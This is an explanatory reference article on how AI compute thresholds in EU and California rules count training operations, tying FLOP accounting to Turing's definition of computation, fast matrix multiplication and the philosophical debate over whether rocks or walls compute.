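# What counts as a computation in compute accounting and AI safety evaluation rules

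## What compute rules count, and why the definition of computation matters

Compute accounting is the practice of adding up the arithmetic used to make an AI model. Some laws now use this total. In the European Union, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train normally has to evaluate it for large-scale risks, and California has set a threshold of 10^26. Applying such a rule requires deciding what counts as an operation and which operations went into which model. Both decisions raise the older question of what computation is, which mathematicians and philosophers have debated since the 1930s, mostly without considering regulation.

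Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which operations are counted. Suppose two companies build identical models from the same text. Each uses 8 × 10^24 operations for the training itself and another 4 × 10^24 to have an older model write part of the training text (synthetic data). Company A keeps the synthetic text private, while Company B publishes it online for anyone to use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind developers but explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, Company A should count the operations used to write that text. This brings its total to 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, while Company B may leave them out and stay below the threshold at 8 × 10^24.

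Two of Meta's Llama models provide a real but less tidy example. The largest of the three sizes of model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 405 billion parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that this model's main training run took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic steps. In December 2024 Meta released a much smaller model, Llama 3.3 70B, and claimed that it performed about as well as the 405B model. Willison (2024) quotes this claim and calls it bold. The standard formula gives the smaller model about 6.3 × 10^24 steps, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

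Most of that gap is real, since a smaller model needs less arithmetic. But SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Meta also used more than 25 million synthetic examples, without reporting which model wrote them. If it was the 405B model, one could argue that the small model owes some of its ability to the large one's training, and that the large one's 3.8 × 10^25 operations should also count toward the small model's total, putting it well over the threshold. The Commission, however, does not require a developer to count the training of a parent model used in distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of another.

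### Networks, passes and FLOP

A language model such as Llama is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions that turns one list of numbers into another. The adjustable numbers in the chain are its parameters, and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large quantity of such numbers arranged in a certain way. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

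To train the network, a developer feeds it text, and in a forward pass the network calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next to measure the error. In a backward pass, it works back through the arithmetic to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Using the finished model, which is called inference, requires only forward passes, as does generating synthetic text with a model.

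The usual unit for all this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say, on numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, and for large language models in which every parameter works on every token the Commission accordingly gives the approximation

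C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute (the total number of operations charged to the making of the model), P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this is where the figure of 6.3 × 10^24 comes from.

Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can have a higher total than a larger one. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens of text comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22.

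FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a rate and a property of hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s in the number format they chose. One A100 running at that rate for a week would execute about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year. In practice it would take longer, because real training runs achieve only part of a chip's peak rate. The two quantities are easy to confuse, and using "FLOPS" for either adds to the confusion. Below, FLOP always means a total.

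### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, or above which the law presumes they begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as a way to determine which companies must meet which obligations, and says thresholds are used this way in nearly every field of regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one for AI, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump later revoked the order. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risk of the most capable general-purpose models. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Those duties are in force. The amendments of July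 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds at length, but they call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, to be used as an "initial filter". They favour it mostly for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with capability across models well enough to identify the ones that deserve a closer look. Finding out whether one of those models can do harm takes a safety evaluation, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour.

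A compute threshold will miss some models that pose risks and catch some that don't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws the line at a single point. To cover models that the threshold misses, the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria. A high count can also mislead. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. That is ten times the amount the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the rules for general-purpose models don't apply because the model performs only one narrow task.

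*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing thresholds and finds that they all measure training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. This can leave out most of the compute used by a popular model, because serving users can take several orders of magnitude more operations than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### Three questions in one word

The word "computation" covers three different things, and a dispute over a compute rule can be about any of them. The three-way division below is this reference's own and does not appear in the AI Act or the Commission's guidelines.

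Hardly anyone doubts that the chips in a data centre compute. There is more doubt about devices that deliver the result of a calculation without going through it in steps, such as a lens that transforms a pattern of light, or a circuit whose voltages settle on an answer. Some philosophers have gone much further and argued that, on a loose enough definition, a rock computes. These disputes are about implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical object that carries it out. Someone has to decide whether an object performs any operations before a law that adds them up can be applied to it.

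Even on an ordinary chip, the unit of computation depends on how one chooses to count. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision (the number of bits used to store each number), so a multiplication of two 4-bit numbers counts as much as one of two 16-bit numbers, though it is far less work for the hardware. Heim and Koessler do not distinguish between floating-point and whole-number operations and refer simply to "operations". The six in the formula above also depends on a counting choice. AI chips commonly perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, which by convention counts as two FLOP. Counting it as one would halve the total, so a model at 1.5 × 10^25 would drop below the European threshold with no change to the model or the machine that trained it.

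Company A and Company B differed on which units belong to a given model, and that choice can change the total by much more than a factor of one and a half. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, a search through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and adjusting the network on the result took about 10^11. Leaving out the search shrinks the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would count the search, arguing that the positions it produced depended on the network's state at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different network.

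People who agree on how to calculate compute still disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because developers make later adjustments so often that measuring again each time is impractical. The AI Act's preamble also includes those adjustments and the generation of synthetic data. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in an undated count that treated different releases built on the same underlying model as one. Erben and colleagues doubt that science alone can determine how to measure training compute, since the answer depends partly on the regulation's purpose.

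### Two general answers

There are two broad views of how to settle what computation is.

On the mathematical view, a formal definition settles what counts as a computation. The best-known definition goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described computation as carrying out a finite list of exact rules on symbols. We can then check whether something meets the definition, just as we can check whether a number is prime. The history of computing machines, on this view, has no bearing on the result. Counting works the same way. Once we fix which steps are elementary, how many of them a procedure takes is a question for proof or calculation.

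The empirical answer is to study the machines that people build and call computers, along with how people use them, and to fit the definition of computation to both. On this view, Turing's definition is a very good account of one family of machines. It could be revised if engineers came to rely on devices that it describes badly, much as biologists revised their idea of a gene once they knew more about what cells do. Defining a unit of computation likewise requires looking at how chips work and how engineers account for compute.

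A person can hold one view about whether an object computes and the other about which operations belong to a model, so the two questions need separate treatment.

If the mathematical answer is right, a regulator can write a definition into the law once, and applying it takes only calculation. Under the empirical answer, the regulator needs people who examine chips, training methods and company practice, and has to expect the definition to change as those do.

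## Turing's definition and the cost of multiplying two matrices

In 1936 a computer was a person, often a clerk who did long sums on paper by following instructions. Alan Turing's definition of computation describes that clerk. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a method that would determine whether any given formula of logic is provable. To prove that no such method exists, Turing first had to define what a method is.

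### The clerk and the machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, considered what a clerk calculating on squared paper can do at any one moment. The clerk uses a finite number of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. He has a finite number of "states of mind", since human memory is limited. He sees only a few squares at a time, changes one symbol at a time and shifts his attention only a short way along the paper. What he does next depends only on the symbols in front of him and his state of mind. Any calculation, however long, consists of such steps, and he uses the paper to record whatever he can't keep in his head.

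Each of those limits becomes a part of the machine. The paper becomes a tape, also divided into squares. The machine is always in one of a finite number of conditions, and it scans one square at a time. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine the next move: the machine may write or erase a symbol on that square, shift one square left or right, and change to another condition. Turing's simplest example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 and so on forever, and this is its whole program:

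| Condition | What the machine does | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prints 0, moves right | 2 |
| 2 | moves right | 3 |
| 3 | prints 1, moves right | 4 |
| 4 | moves right | 1 |

The machine leaves every other square blank. In harder examples those squares hold rough notes, which the machine can erase.

Because the table is finite, it can be written as a string of symbols, and Turing converted this one into a 47-digit number. A machine can then take another machine's table as its input. Turing described a universal machine that reads any such table from its tape and prints whatever that table's machine would print. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, this universal machine has the basic logic of an all-purpose computer that stores its own program. Turing also used the numbering to show that no machine can determine, for every table, whether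 the machine it describes will go on printing digits forever. From this he showed that the method Hilbert sought does not exist.

### The Church-Turing thesis and attempts to prove it

The Church-Turing thesis is the further claim that Turing's machines can do everything a clerk can do. In Boker and Dershowitz's version, some Turing machine can reach the result of any effective computation, and some effective computation can reach the result of any Turing machine. "Effective" means, roughly, that a clerk with unlimited time and paper could do it by following rules, without needing any insight. Alonzo Church, an American logician, had just proposed a definition that looked quite different, and Turing outlined a proof that the two were equivalent. That agreement persuaded many people. Turing reported in 1948 that logicians now accepted his machines as the correct account of working by rule,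 as quoted in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

Many hold that nobody can prove the thesis, because a proof requires exactly defined terms and "what a clerk can do by following rules" isn't exactly defined. New World Encyclopedia's *Alonzo Church* calls the thesis a definition, which one can adopt or reject but not prove. Turing conceded that any argument for the thesis would have to appeal to intuition.

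Others think the informal side can be made precise. In 1980 Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, published four principles about machines in general, including machines with many parts working at once, which a clerk with one pencil cannot imitate directly. One principle, local causation, says that what happens to a part of the machine in one step depends only on its near surroundings. According to New World Encyclopedia, Gandy proved that the successive states of any device that satisfies the principles form a computable sequence.

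Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, did something similar for step-by-step procedures and call the result a proof. They start from three postulates. First, an algorithm passes through a sequence of states, one step at a time. Second, each state is a collection of objects with operations on them, and the algorithm can't depend on what the objects are made of. Third, each step examines only a bounded part of the state. A further requirement limits the initial operations to plainly computable ones, such as adding one, so that no basic step is uncomputable. It follows that a Turing machine can calculate any function on whole numbers that can be calculated by effective means. Kurt Gödel, among others, had suggested that such a derivation might be possible.

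The axioms now seem to need the support that the thesis needed before. Mathematics alone doesn't establish that each step of an algorithm examines only a bounded part of the state. That is a claim about algorithms as people know them, and the evidence for it is the kind Turing gave, that it is hard to picture a clerk working any other way. The derivation is still useful because a sceptic now has to name the axiom that fails, and nobody has produced a procedure that a clerk could follow and a Turing machine could not. So the best case for the mathematical view of computation still rests partly on a judgement, shared by almost everyone, about what people do when they calculate.

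### Neural networks and unlimited precision

Deep learning clearly fits Turing's definition, at least when it runs on digital hardware. A language model has a finite number of parameters, each stored in a fixed number of bits, and the software that trains or runs it is a finite list of exact instructions. A Turing machine with enough tape and time could therefore train Llama 3.3. The randomness in how a model picks its next token makes little difference, since it normally comes from a random-number generator that is itself a program.

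Under Turing's definition, a spreadsheet that adds up a company's expenses is a finite program, just as an AI model is, so a law that applied to "anything that computes" would apply to all software. Lawmakers have therefore had to look for another test to distinguish AI from other software.

In one line of research, neural networks seem to fall outside Turing's definition. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) studies recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back into one another at every tick. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous values and squashes the result into a limited range. If the weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), such networks can simulate every Turing machine, in a number of ticks proportional to the number of moves the machine makes. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

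In simplified form, a network with a fixed number of units can represent an unlimited tape by storing its symbols as the digits of a single number. A tape that reads 0 1 1 0 becomes 0.0110. To remove the first symbol, the network multiplies by ten and subtracts the whole-number part. To add a symbol at the front, it divides by ten and adds the new digit in the first decimal place. These are weighted sums, which the units already calculate. Because the tape can grow without limit, the number must be able to have any number of digits. A number stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 binary symbols, so when the tape is longer than that, the chip rounds the number and loses the remaining symbols.

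With real-valued weights, which can have infinitely many digits in no repeating pattern, the networks can compute more than Turing machines. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, showed that they have unbounded computational power if they are allowed exponential time. For example, the digits of a weight could list the answer to every yes-or-no question of some type, including questions that no Turing machine can answer, and the network would only have to read off the right digit. There are 2^n possible questions of n binary digits, so reaching that digit may take exponentially many steps. If the number of steps may grow only as a power of n, the networks can no longer compute everything, though they can still compute more than Turing machines.

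The theorem is correct, but it has very little bearing on AI. The weight contained the answers from the start, and nobody has a way to find that weight, let alone store it. Noise in any real device also makes the digits unreadable after a certain point. In simple networks that data pass through only once, the infinite digits don't help. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, showed that rational weights suffice for networks of this kind built from straight-line pieces.

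### One product, several totals

A compute threshold depends on how much computing went into a model, and Turing's definition doesn't determine that amount. In his paper, Turing notes that the four-line table above can be reduced to a single condition if the machine may take several actions in one move. On a blank tape, the machine prints 0. After a 0 it goes two squares right and prints 1, and after a 1 it goes two squares right and prints 0. Both tables produce the same digits, but printing a thousand of them takes 1,999 moves with the first table and 1,000 with the shorter one.

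Something similar happens with matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a training run. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, one pairs each row of the left matrix with each column of the right one, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), where the top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications and one addition, so the school method needs 8 multiplications and 4 additions.

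Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal*, found a way to do it with 7 multiplications. Call the entries of the left matrix a, b, c, d and those of the right matrix e, f, g, h, reading along the rows. Following the version in Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, one first calculates seven products:

| Product | In the example |
|---|---|
| p1 = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
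| p2 = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p3 = a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| p4 = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p5 = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p6 = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p7 = (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

The top left entry is then p1 + p4 − p5 + p7 = 19, the top right is p3 + p5 = 22, the bottom left is p2 + p4 = 43 and the bottom right is p1 − p2 + p3 + p6 = 50. This method takes 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, for a total of 25 operations, more than twice the 12 that the standard method takes.

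Strassen's formulas save operations on large matrices because a, b, c and the rest don't have to be numbers. One can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block as an entry, and the formulas still hold because they never swap the order of two factors. Multiplying two blocks with m rows and m columns takes about 2m³ operations, while adding them takes only m². For large blocks, then, avoiding one multiplication saves far more operations than 14 extra additions add. For matrices with an even number of rows, cutting once reduces the total starting at 16 rows. One can then use the same formulas to multiply the blocks, and the blocks inside those. Strassen proved that multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns this way takes fewer than 4.7 × n^2.81 operations, compared with about 2n³ by the school method.

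For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the formulas that Bläser and Strassen give lead to these counts, in millions:

| Method | Multiplications | Additions and subtractions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method throughout | 1,074 | 1,073 | 2,146 |
| Strassen's, down to single numbers | 282 | 1,689 | 1,971 |
| Strassen's six times, then the school method on 16-row blocks | 482 | 626 | 1,108 |

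All three methods give the same matrix, apart from rounding. Which one takes the least computation depends on which operations are counted. Mathematicians who study these algorithms often count only multiplications, which Bläser calls the Ostrowski measure, and by that measure Strassen's method is best when applied at every level of the recursion. If additions count the same as multiplications, the mixed method is best by a wide margin. Bläser notes that on today's chips an addition takes about as many cycles as a multiplication, but he still thinks ignoring additions is meaningful, because that is how one finds methods like Strassen's.

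Suppose a training run takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, all in matrix products of this size, and the developer switches from the school method to the mixed one. The chips would then execute about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run would fall below the European threshold while producing practically the same model. But the total under the Commission's formula, 6 × P × D, would stay at 1.5 × 10^25, because the factor of 6 is based on the school method.

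As far as is publicly known, large training runs use the school method, so this loophole is only theoretical for now. Harry Lewis, who edited a 2021 anthology that reprints Strassen's paper, says the algorithm is tricky to implement both correctly and efficiently, but useful in practice when implemented well.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

Researchers are still finding methods that need fewer multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice on 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 48 with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program. The system runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. In this case, the program searched for ways to multiply matrices.

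Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The result is for matrices of complex numbers, which combine an ordinary number with a multiple of the square root of −1. An earlier search had already reached 47 multiplications for arithmetic on single bits. Older methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary numbers, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't be used to multiply larger matrices.

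Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the result had much practical value. Davis read the paper as saying that the method needs complex multiplications even when both matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so if that reading is right, "48" could mean anything from 50 to 144 multiplications of the kind a chip performs. The objection was good, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), from the same month, removed the need for complex numbers.

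Using fewer multiplications can require more additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) cuts the other operations that go with the 48 multiplications from 315 to 204, for a total of 252. The best comparable method with 49 multiplications needs 156 others, for a total of 205, and the school method needs 112 operations in all. The method with the fewest multiplications therefore has the highest total on a single pair of 4×4 matrices. It needs fewer operations than Strassen's method on large enough matrices, because its operation count grows as n^2.792 rather than n^2.807. Going by the leading terms that the paper gives for these versions of the two methods, the crossover comes at about 24 million rows. The paper's most refined variant overtakes the equivalent refinement of Strassen's method at about 4,500 rows.

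AlphaEvolve did speed up the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by a different route. According to Davis, it found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications, which reduced training time by 1%. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so a saving like this wouldn't show up in a FLOP total.

Nobody knows the smallest number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices. Even for 3×3 matrices, Bläser could only place the minimum number of multiplications between 19 and 23. For large n×n matrices, the best known methods need about n^2.37 operations, and nobody has ruled out an exponent as low as 2. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to lower the known exponent slightly, with a separate check in exact arithmetic. The methods behind these exponents are far too unwieldy to use. Still,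 because the minimum is unknown, a regulator can't define training compute as the amount of arithmetic a model really needs, and can only count the operations that a particular procedure uses.

### Why 10^25 needs a machine model

The count also depends on the machine. To check whether a text of a million symbols reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to move its head back and forth between the two ends, which takes about 5 × 10^11 moves. With a second tape, it can copy the text and compare the original with the copy read backwards, which takes about 3 million moves.

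Computer scientists accept gaps like this because of the invariance thesis, which holds that if one reasonable machine model takes T steps to do a job, any other can do it in at most a constant times some fixed power of T, such as T² or T³. Course notes from Hope College quote a well-known 1997 version by Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani, in which a reasonable model is one that somebody could in principle build. Like the Church-Turing thesis, the invariance thesis is supported by examples and has not been proved, but it is less certain. Bernstein and Vazirani's paper gives evidence that quantum computers are an exception.

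The invariance thesis is good enough for separating problems where the number of steps grows as a power of the problem's size from those where it grows exponentially, since squaring a power of n gives another power of n. But a legal threshold is a single number. A job that takes 10^25 steps on one reasonable machine could take 10^50 on another, and the two would be equivalent under the thesis. The figure 10^25 therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the machine.

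The AI Act counts floating-point operations, which specifies a machine at least roughly. On this machine, each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, and fetching a number from memory counts as none. A different choice of machine would give a very different total. In a common 16-bit format, each number has 11 significant binary digits, so multiplying two of them by the school method takes 121 multiplications of single bits. A run with equal numbers of multiplications and additions would therefore take more than 6 × 10^26 bit operations for every 10^25 FLOP. On a one-tape Turing machine, most of the steps would go to fetching numbers. Llama 3.3's 70 billion parameters would fill about 10^12 squares at 16 bits each, and moving the head from one end to the other once would take that many steps.

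Compute rules count floating-point operations because AI chips perform them and engineers already count them. The rest is arithmetic, provided the law also specifies whether to count the operations the chips executed or those the school method of multiplying matrices would have taken.

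## The rock and the wall: can any physical object be said to compute?

A chip contains voltages, and a floating-point multiplication is a piece of mathematics, so we need a way to connect the two before we can say that the chip performed one. The simplest way is to sort the chip's physical states into groups and let each group stand for one state in the mathematical description. If the chip moves from group to group in the right order, then by this test it carries out that computation.

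The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this idea the simple mapping account and traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who proposed it in the 1960s. Its appeal is that a computer's material doesn't matter. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, collects examples from writers who were pleased by this, including computers made of cogs, water pipes or transistors, of cats, mice and cheese, or of a flock of trained pigeons. Each can run the same program as long as something in it can be matched with the 0s and 1s, but a rock also has states that might be matched this way.

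### A rock that alternates

An automaton is an abstract machine that consists of a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of the simplest has two states, A and B, and always moves from one to the other. Suppose a rock lies in the morning sun and gets warmer:

| Time | Temperature | Physical state | Matched with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10° | s1 | A |
| 10:00 | 11° | s2 | B |
| 11:00 | 12° | s3 | A |
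| 12:00 | 13° | s4 | B |

The rock passes through A, B, A, B, so on the simple mapping account it implements the automaton. If we instead match s3 with a third state C, and s4 with A, the rock implements an automaton that cycles through three states, and nothing about the rock makes either matching better than the other.

### Putnam's proof

Putnam turned this into a general argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017) quotes his theorem as "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton has a limited number of states.

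The proof rests on two assumptions about physics. The first, which plays only a small part, is roughly that physical fields vary without jumps. The second is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because light and gravity from some natural clock are always reaching it and changing it slightly.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in steps. Take any object, say a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s1 be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, these sets don't overlap, and the rock is always in exactly one of them. Now let A mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B mean "s2, s4 or s6". The rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as an automaton that alternates between two states would. For a different automaton,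 we list the seven states it would pass through and group the minutes to match. The method works for any automaton that takes no input, over any length of time.

Putnam was arguing against functionalism, a theory of mind he had helped to found. It holds that having a mind means having the right organisation, whatever the material. In the computational version, that organisation is an automaton. If a rock implements every automaton, it also implements that one, so the rock would have a mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism could not be the basis of a theory of mind.

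Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argued that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, no matter what happens inside. A rock can't implement a pocket calculator, because pressing it doesn't produce an answer. Chalmers shows how odd Putnam's claim is by comparing two machines. One prints 0 whatever number it gets. The other goes through a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, and then prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second. Anyone counting operations would want to record far more for the second machine, but Putnam's view gives them no basis for doing so.

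### Searle's wall

Searle made a similar claim without a detailed proof. He said the wall behind his back was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every other program too.

Searle's main conclusion didn't depend on the wall. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude it, for example by requiring causal relations between the states, and he mentioned unpublished work by Brian Cantwell Smith and others on more realistic definitions. But he thought that under any definition, 0s and 1s would still not be physical features in the way that mass is. In his view, a voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. He wrote, "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." Similarly,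 we might find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it as one.

These are two separate claims, and a reply to one may not answer the other. Most of the literature deals with the wall. Schweizer notes in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* that defenders of the computational theory of mind generally accept that an unrestricted mapping account is hopeless, and try to save the theory by adding constraints on the mapping.

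### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the computation only to what the rock happened to do. A rule such as "from A, go to B" also covers occasions that never arose, so the object must go to B whenever it is in state A, however it got there. The rock in the sun fails this test. If clouds had come over at 10:00, it might have cooled from 11° back to 10° and never reached 12°.

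An automaton may also have states that it doesn't enter on a particular run. If C is one of them and the rules include "from C, go to D", then an object that implements the automaton must be able to enter C, and must go to D if it does. Putnam's construction doesn't include any physical state for C. It reproduces only a trace, the list of states from a single run. A videotape of someone's life similarly shows the events in order, but it can't respond to anything.

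This seems to dispose of the rock, but Chalmers found that a small repair brings the problem back. Give the rock a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever the surroundings do, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where one sets it. A mark scratched on the rock would do for the dial. Now take an automaton with three states, in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A, and label the combinations of clock and dial like this:

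| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the object reliably alternates between states A and B. It never enters state C, but if somebody had set the dial to 2 at the start, it would have been in C and then gone to A, as the rules require. With enough ticks and dial positions, this works for every automaton without input.

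Chalmers answers that automata without input are too simple to matter. Each one goes through a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat. When an automaton has input, its next state depends on both the input and its present state, so an object that implements it would also have to respond correctly to inputs it never received. The clock and dial can't do this, because they go through the same sequence whatever the input.

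An object can get around even this restriction if it keeps a list of every input it has received. Each possible history of inputs then leaves it in a different physical state, and one can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. Adding such a list and a dial to a machine that always prints 0 therefore makes it implement the machine that tests for primes. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but says "it seems that we are stuck with it", at least for automata of this kind. The list only records inputs, so whoever writes the labels has to do the testing for primes.

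Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied to Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers had already granted something close to that, so they disagree over whether a trace is enough. That question is hard for minds. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had asked how disabling an idle part of a system could change its conscious experience, when this affects only what the system would have done under other conditions. A trace doesn't seem to be enough for arithmetic. A broken calculator that always shows 15 gives the correct answer to 3 × 5, but we know it hasn't multiplied anything because it would have shown 15 for 2 × 7 as well.

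### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers traced the remaining problem to these automata having states with no inner structure, which lets any physical state stand for any one of them. In a real computer, the state of the memory consists of the states of many separate cells. He therefore defined a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components. To implement it, an object must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions together must produce the right next state from every combination of values.

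This is a much harder test. A circuit that adds two 16-bit numbers holds them in 32 separate places, each of which can be 0 or 1. That makes about 4.3 billion combinations, and the circuit has to be built to produce the right sum for every one. No ordinary rock comes close to having 32 regions that can vary independently and responding correctly to all 4.3 billion settings.

Keeping records no longer helps much either. A region that records only its own past and the inputs lacks the information about the other regions that it needs for the next step, so every region has to record the whole previous state of every region. With three regions, each record then triples in length at every step, and the object would soon outgrow the known universe. After 100 steps, each record would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original length.

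Chalmers still thought that a correct definition should exclude such objects even in principle, but he left open how. He also worried that his definition excludes too much. Computers with virtual memory store data wherever there is free space, so a given component may not have a region of its own. Nearly all modern computers work this way, so the condition has to be loosened, or applied in two stages, to include them.

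It also implies that every object computes something. Any object implements the automaton that has one state and stays in it, and most objects implement some automaton with two states. This view is called limited pancomputationalism, while the unlimited version holds that everything computes everything. Chalmers accepts the limited version because it does no harm to his theory, since only a small fraction of objects implement any given complicated automaton. He replies to Searle that an observer can choose which of an object's automata to talk about, but not which ones it implements.

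Chalmers shows that a chip has a causal structure which the wall lacks. That seems to answer Searle's claim about the wall, but I'm not sure it fully answers his other claim. Searle could agree about the structure and still say that it counts as arithmetic only because people read it that way.

### Labels written after the fact

Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing, took a different approach in 1996, which Scheutz (1998) describes in detail in *Do Walls Compute After All?* Copeland starts from a labelling scheme, which picks out parts of an object and gives a method for finding each part's label at any time. On his account, an object computes a function if, under some labelling scheme, a formal description of a computer and its program is true of the object.

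Without further limits, this still allows the wall to count as running WordStar. Someone could run WordStar on a real computer, record the contents of its registers (the small stores inside the processor) at each step, and then attach those records as labels to successive states of the wall. Copeland objected that all the computing took place outside the wall, in the machine that produced the records, that the labels cover only the period of the recording, and that they don't show what the wall would have done if somebody had pressed a different key. He therefore proposed that an "honest" labelling must not be made up after the fact and must give true answers about what the machine would have done in other circumstances.

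The ban on labels made up afterwards addresses the most obvious problem with the wall, that nobody could use it to write a letter. But timing can't be the whole test. Somebody could run the program today and use the records to label the states that a clock will pass through tomorrow. Those labels would exist in advance, but the clock would only tick, without doing any of the calculation. The condition works better if it excludes any labelling that requires someone to do the calculation elsewhere first.

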